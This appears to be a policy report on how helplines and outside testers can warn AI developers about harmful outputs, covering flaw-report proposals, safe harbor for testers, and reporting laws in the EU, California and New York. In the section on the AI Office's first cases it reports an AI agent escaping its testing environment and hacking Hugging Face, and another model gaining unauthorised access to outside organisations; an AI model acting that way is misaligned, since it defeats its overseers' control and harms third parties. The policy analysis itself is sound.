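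The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This is good evidence that companies rarely acknowledge harm to outsiders in these documents. The filings are a poor guide to whether companies fix the problems, because a company can repair a chatbot without telling its shareholders. American law requires it to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

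There is better evidence for audits. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after independent testers published those gaps. Such an audit gives a named company a number to lower, and outsiders can check it again. Database entries rarely contain enough technical detail for that. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) also notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, which AIID has no power to require.

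### The proposal for flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting faults directly to the companies that can fix them. Its three parts are a standard report form, legal protection for people who test AI in good faith, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every affected developer. A report would describe a flaw, meaning a fault that others can reproduce and that could cause harm, so people could send one before anyone is harmed or a news article appears.

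A standard form could help the Durban nurse, who had to choose "other" on the app company's web form. The example below and its headings are invented. The headings cover what a developer would need in order to check her warning.

| Part of the report | What the nurse writes |
| --- | --- |
| Sender | A maternal health helpline in Durban, with a phone number for urgent questions |
| Product | The pregnancy app and its version number; underlying model unknown |
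| Date and language | Two conversations this week, both in Zulu |
| Question | The callers' exact words, with an English translation |
| Answer | Rest, drink water and try a herbal tea |
| Why it is wrong | Severe headache and blurred vision in late pregnancy can mean pre-eclampsia; the user should go to hospital at once |
| How often it happens | In 30 new conversations with the same question, four gave the dangerous advice |
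| People at risk | Pregnant women who write in Zulu; other languages not tested |
| Harm so far | Two women asked the chatbot before they called; both are now in hospital |
| Privacy | Both callers agree to share their questions but not their names |
| Next step | The helpline will warn local clinics today and wants to test any fix |

The count of four in 30 would have kept the employee in the original example from closing the case after a single try in English. If the true rate is 13 percent, he would need 21 tries in Zulu to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the bad answer. But 30 conversations are a small sample, and the true rate could be as low as about 4 percent, so he should try about 80 times before deciding that he can't reproduce the fault.

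The coordination centre could help with the line about the underlying model. The nurse knows only the app, but the centre could ask the app company which model it uses and then look for the same fault in other apps built on it. It could also tell the model's developer, which in this example cannot change copies already downloaded but could correct the next version. The centre could also run the 30 tests, which would be a lot to ask of a nurse on duty. To do this for helplines, it would need staff who read languages such as Zulu and can tell when a report can't wait until Monday.

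### Why testers want legal protection

Outsiders who look for flaws sometimes have to break a company's terms of service. CCDH's researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and disguised their location to test ChatGPT. An automated system might flag even the nurse's 30 questions, because they come from one account and repeatedly describe the same emergency.

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which wants communities to be able to find and reduce flaws in the AI that affects them, has backed an open letter asking companies to adopt a voluntary *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish good-faith testing of their AI. *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, by Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, warns that researchers who do this testing can lose their accounts or be sued. The fear of lawsuits has some basis, since X Corp. sued CCDH over its research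 on the social network X, though a court dismissed the case.

Whether the promise helps local groups would depend on its terms. If a company alone judges what counts as good faith, its harshest critics have little reason to rely on the promise. If the promise covers only people with a university post or a record in security research, a helpline gets no protection. A safer rule would protect anyone who tests no more than necessary, avoids exposing other people's data, and reports what they find.

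A company also can't waive the law or someone else's rights. Testing whether an image generator will undress a real woman requires a photograph of someone who has consented, and testing whether it will do so to a child could be a crime even with the developer's permission. For those cases, researchers would need an exception from lawmakers or have to leave the testing to the developer and the authorities.

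Companies have reason to be cautious, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a tester, and a blanket promise would make it harder to ban that person. This is a good argument for conditions, such as registering a test in advance when it involves dangerous material, but it hardly applies to a nurse who asks about headaches.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

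The proposal borrows from how software companies handle security flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. If many products contain the same faulty code, a coordination centre can alert all their makers at once, and a public identification number lets everyone check that they mean the same flaw.

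Keeping a software flaw secret until the patch is ready makes sense because publishing it earlier would help attackers. The Durban flaw can cause harm without an attacker. Pregnant women will keep trusting an app that the nurse knows is unsafe while the flaw stays secret, so she should warn the public immediately. The software rule still works for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison, because the danger comes from people who would use the prompt. A flaw report should therefore state who could cause harm if the details became public.

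A model also can't be patched the way ordinary software can. A programmer can often point to the faulty line of code and show that the new version no longer runs it, but after the app company changes its instructions, the bad answer may only become rarer. If the nurse repeats her 30 conversations and sees no bad answers, the true rate could still be about 10 percent. She would need roughly 300 clean runs to be confident that the rate was below 1 percent. The company would then have to decide what rate is low enough, and retraining the model to reach it could make other answers worse.

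People may not agree that there is a flaw. Doctors would agree on the correct answer about suspected pre-eclampsia, but many social harms have no correct answer. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. The outlets could prove the loss, but they could not tell Google which ranking would have been right, and any change would take visitors from other sites. Adding the expected answer to a report form cannot settle this, because someone would have to weigh press freedom against other goals, and engineers have no special authority to do so.

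Some harms don't appear in any single output. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation has seen people damage a woman's reputation with an ordinary picture and a suggestive caption. An image generator that produced such a picture would have worked as intended. The foundation's helpline can explain why the combination is dangerous, but no engineer could reproduce the harm by running a prompt.

The people who report these harms also differ from security researchers, who know the terms, can write code to repeat a test and may earn money or a reputation from a good report. A helpline worker has callers waiting. A long technical form would therefore favour the people who already find it easiest to reach a developer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), written after a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, lists among the field's gaps the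 lack of ways for the most affected communities to take part. The coordination centre could reduce this problem by accepting phone calls or voice messages and completing the form itself.

Other parts of security practice are still worth copying. Whether or not a fault has a clean fix, a company can easily give the person who found it a receipt, a case number and a named contact, and let them check the correction before it closes the case.

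### What developers have adopted

Developers have made the most progress on bounties, but OpenAI's safety bounty considers harmful answers only case by case, and Anthropic's security bounty excludes them. If a company legally protected only the testing its bounty covers, someone testing a model for bad medical advice would get neither payment nor protection.

Bounties could also improve how companies respond to reports. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to research suggesting that disclosure programs help organisations learn to turn a report into a change that reduces harm. For the Durban report to lead to such a change, someone at the company would need to be responsible for dangerous answers as well as security flaws.

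Security companies are also working on a way to share reports. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, asked for comments on draft guidelines known as SAFE, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. The draft, from an alliance of 120 organisations, sets out how they could exchange information about AI security incidents and near misses. This resembles the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues want, but it is for threats to computer systems, so a helpline's report about herbal tea would fall outside its scope.

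A few outsiders now have much closer access. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI allowed embedded evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, to work inside the companies. These evaluators can question employees and examine material that the public never sees. The nurse has to use the same web form as everyone else and may not get a reply.

Some of this difference is justified. Evaluators handle trade secrets and security-sensitive information, so a company has to vet them and can admit only a few. A helpline can report a bad answer without seeing the model's training data, but it needs an employee at the company who will look at the report and tell it the result. METR could not replace the helpline, because nothing inside Anthropic or OpenAI shows that two women in Durban drank tea instead of going to hospital.

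Embedded evaluators could, however, investigate what happens to warnings after they arrive, which outsiders have had to guess at. They could randomly sample 100 reports of dangerous answers, including some in languages other than English, and trace each one through the company's records. That would show how long the report waited, whether the person who opened it could read it, how many times anyone tried to reproduce the answer, and whether the product changed. If the evaluators published the totals, helplines could better judge whether reporting to the company is worth their time.

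## Laws that require AI companies to report or act

A company can ignore a helpline's flaw report or an entry in an incident database without breaking any law. But the EU and California require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will from January 2027. A US federal law requires social platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Most of these duties begin when the company learns of the harm, so an outside warning triggers them only if receiving it counts as learning of the harm.

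### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include tools for sorting job applicants and scoring borrowers. Under Article 73, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the company that puts such a system on the market under its own name must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to:

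- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The company normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure failure or a widespread infringement. The company must also investigate and correct the problem. Article 73 doesn't specify how the company has to find out, so an email from a helpline could start the reporting period.

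The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health. The cases of the two callers in the Durban example might have met that part of the test if the callers had lived in Lisbon. But an ordinary pregnancy chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system, and if the law treated it as a medical device, the company would report harm to health under medical device rules instead.

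Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July, however, the EU adopted amendments, published on EUR-Lex, that postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules include most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until that definition applies. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

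Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

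Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

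Signatories to the Code also promise to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, which gives them a reason to read AIID. They promise to tell users and other third parties about direct reporting channels, "if available", but these commitments don't require them to reply to a person who uses one.

The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to read incoming reports can get more time to file its own. Suppose a helpline in Dublin emails a developer on 1 March about a man who died after a chatbot gave him dangerous advice, and attaches the conversation. If an employee reads the email that day, the first report is due by 11 March. If nobody reads it until 20 April, the developer can argue that it has until 30 April.

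### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office has started by asking about hacking rather than bad advice. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office requested information from both companies about two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

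Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A helpline is unlikely to know whether the Act covers its case when specialist lawyers can't agree on whether it covers a hack.

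### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

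The definition excludes nearly all the harms that helplines see. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
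- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A smaller number of injuries can count if someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. A model that deceives the developer to get around its controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Dangerous advice to pregnant women would not qualify, even if advice given in separate conversations killed 51 of them. Neither would Grok's sexualised images or, on the known facts, ChatGPT's conversations with Jesse Van Rootselaar.

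The public can report incidents to Cal OES through a portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The law doesn't require it to forward public reports to the developer, so a group that wants to start the developer's 15-day reporting period should also write to the company. Nobody can obtain developers' reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025), but the office will publish summaries starting in 2027.

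SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them and a list of the languages each new model supports. Developers don't have to answer the messages they receive, but one that lists Zulu, for example, can hardly argue that it had no reason to expect questions in Zulu.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did. An outside researcher could supply those facts, and the developer would then have to meet the deadline even if it hadn't finished its own investigation. As in California, the state may review reports from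 members of the public but doesn't have to.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York law creates no private right of action, so a group whose warning a developer ignored couldn't sue under it (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026)).

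### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The federal Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The deadline fell four months after the surge in Grok's sexualised images. Platforms must remove an intimate image shared without consent, including an AI-made one, within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

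The request can come from the person in the image or from someone she has authorised, such as a helpline. The deadline runs from when the platform receives the request, not from when it decides the harm is serious enough.

But the rule mainly covers services where users share content, so it usually doesn't apply to the maker of the image tool or to a chatbot's private answers.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who is told | Can an outside warning start the clock? | Status in December 2026 |
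| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Yes, once the company is aware of the incident | Formally in force, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, once the developer knows that its model was involved | In force and enforceable; the Code is voluntary |
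| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | California's emergency office; another authority if danger is imminent | Yes, if the developer discovers the incident that way | In force |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | New York's Department of Financial Services; another authority if danger is imminent | Yes, if it supports a reasonable belief | Starts 1 January 2027 |
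| Take It Down Act | Valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours to remove it | Nobody; the platform has to act | Yes, with the victim's authority | In force |

### Complaints that civil society can bring

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation can complain to an authority about a suspected breach. The July amendments put the AI Office in charge of systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office may use its powers after such a complaint, but the amendments set no deadline for it to reply to the complainant.

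If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach of the Act, the AI Office has at most four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. A helpline may therefore do better to persuade its national authority to make the request than to approach the AI Office itself. Either way, the helpline has to allege a breach, and a dangerous answer doesn't prove that there was one.

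In Britain, groups have been able to send Ofcom super-complaints under the Online Safety Act since the end of 2025. A super-complaint is about a feature or practice that may cause significant harm, rather than a single post. The group must show that it represents users or the public, has relevant expertise and is independent of the companies. Ofcom then has about four months to respond.

A complaint about one company is admissible only if it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. A group could probably have met that test with Grok's account on X. It would have had more trouble with Grok's separate app, because Ofcom's investigation doesn't cover xAI.

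The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies offer a slower route that covers more countries. More than 50 governments have agreed to run a national contact point, an office that hears complaints about alleged breaches of the guidelines. Since 2023, the guidelines have explicitly covered the development and use of technology. A local group can bring a complaint, and the office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions.

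South Africa has not signed up, so the Durban helpline would normally complain in the developer's home country. The company can refuse mediation, and the contact point can't fine it or order it to change a product. The process often takes a year or more, so it is less suited to urgent dangers than to long-running problems, such as a developer's repeated failure to answer reports in African languages.

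India's rules for online intermediaries come closest to what a helpline needs. An intermediary must acknowledge a complaint from a user or victim within 24 hours and resolve most complaints within seven days, a limit that was 15 days until a February 2026 amendment. Large social media companies must also provide a ticket number and, where reasonable, explain what they did or why they did nothing. Someone who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a government-appointed committee.

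These rules are for services that carry other people's content, so it is unclear how far they cover answers written by a company's own model. The appeals committee is a risk in a country whose government wants posts that criticize it removed. A similar system for chatbots would need an appeal body that ministers don't control.

### A duty to answer warnings

None of the AI laws above requires a developer to acknowledge a warning, assess it by a deadline, give the sender reasons and tell a regulator about the most serious cases. However, each step has a precedent that lawmakers could build on. The rule below is hypothetical.

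| Step | What the company would do | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge | Send a receipt and case number within 24 hours | India's rules for intermediaries |
| Assess | Check the warning within 72 hours if someone could die, and within 15 days otherwise | The deadlines in New York and the EU |
| Give reasons | Tell the sender what it tested, in which language and how many times, and what it changed | India's rule for large social media companies |
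| Report upward | Tell a regulator about confirmed dangers, and about urgent warnings it rejected or missed the deadline for | The Code of Practice, for serious incidents |

The deadlines would run from the day the warning arrives, as in the Take It Down Act. In the Dublin example, the developer would have to assess the email by 4 March, whether or not anyone had opened it. The developer could still conclude that its chatbot had not contributed to the death, but it would have to look into the warning and explain its conclusion.

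Current laws mostly let AI companies decide whether they have something to report. OpenAI made a similar decision in Tumbler Ridge about whether to call the police. If companies told a regulator about the urgent warnings they rejected, it would address this weakness. The regulator could check a random sample, and might notice that several companies had dismissed reports of the same fault in the same underlying model.

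Congress is considering a different approach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. These powers could stop an unsafe model before release, but they would not by themselves require a developer to respond to a helpline afterwards. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to read warnings but would not set a deadline for answering them.

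### Objections to such a duty

Small companies would find the duty hardest to meet. California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a start-up with five employees can't keep someone on call who reads Zulu. But exempting all small companies would also exempt the Durban app, the kind of product in which a helpline is likely to find a problem.

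The work would mostly grow with the number of users. Suppose one user in 10,000 leads to a warning each year and each warning takes four hours to handle. An app with 100,000 users would get ten warnings a year, which would take 40 hours to handle, or about one working week. A chatbot with 800 million users would get 80,000 warnings, enough work for 200 people at 1,600 hours a year each. A company with that many users should be able to afford a team that large.

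These figures leave out fixed costs such as translation and medical advice, which burden small firms more. A public coordination centre, like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for flaw reports, could provide both services. Small firms could also send the regulator a shorter report. They should still have to send a receipt and check any warning that someone might die, because the danger to the user doesn't depend on how many employees the company has.

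Companies that face fines might also report too much, as Diab feared they would under a duty to report threats to the police. In its draft guidance, the Commission similarly defends limiting reports to serious incidents as a way to filter out those that need no action. Campaigners or an automated system could also flood companies with complaints.

The proposed duty would reduce this problem by requiring a company to answer every genuine warning but report to the regulator only confirmed dangers and the urgent cases it had rejected or left too long. The company could group identical complaints and, as under the EU's rules on notices, stop processing messages from people who repeatedly send baseless ones. Companies would be less tempted to report defensively if a report didn't count against them. The Commission already states in its template for general-purpose models that reporting an incident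 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Some over-reporting would remain, and regulators would need enough staff to deal with it.

The filter can also exclude the cases that local groups know best. California and New York set the threshold at catastrophes, which suits the purpose of their laws but leaves ordinary deaths and injuries to other rules. The EU's threshold for harm to health is much lower, since one person's hospital stay can be enough. For breaches of fundamental rights, though, the Commission's draft would require a report only if the interference is significant and on a "large scale".

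A local group can rarely show how common a dangerous answer is, because only the developer can count similar answers. Lawmakers could therefore keep a high threshold for when a developer must report to the regulator, but require it to search its records after one credible warning. Suppose a refugee organisation told the developer about two dangerous answers on contacting an embassy. If the developer found 400 such answers, it would have to report them to the regulator. If it found only those two, it would still have to correct the fault and tell the organisation what it had found.
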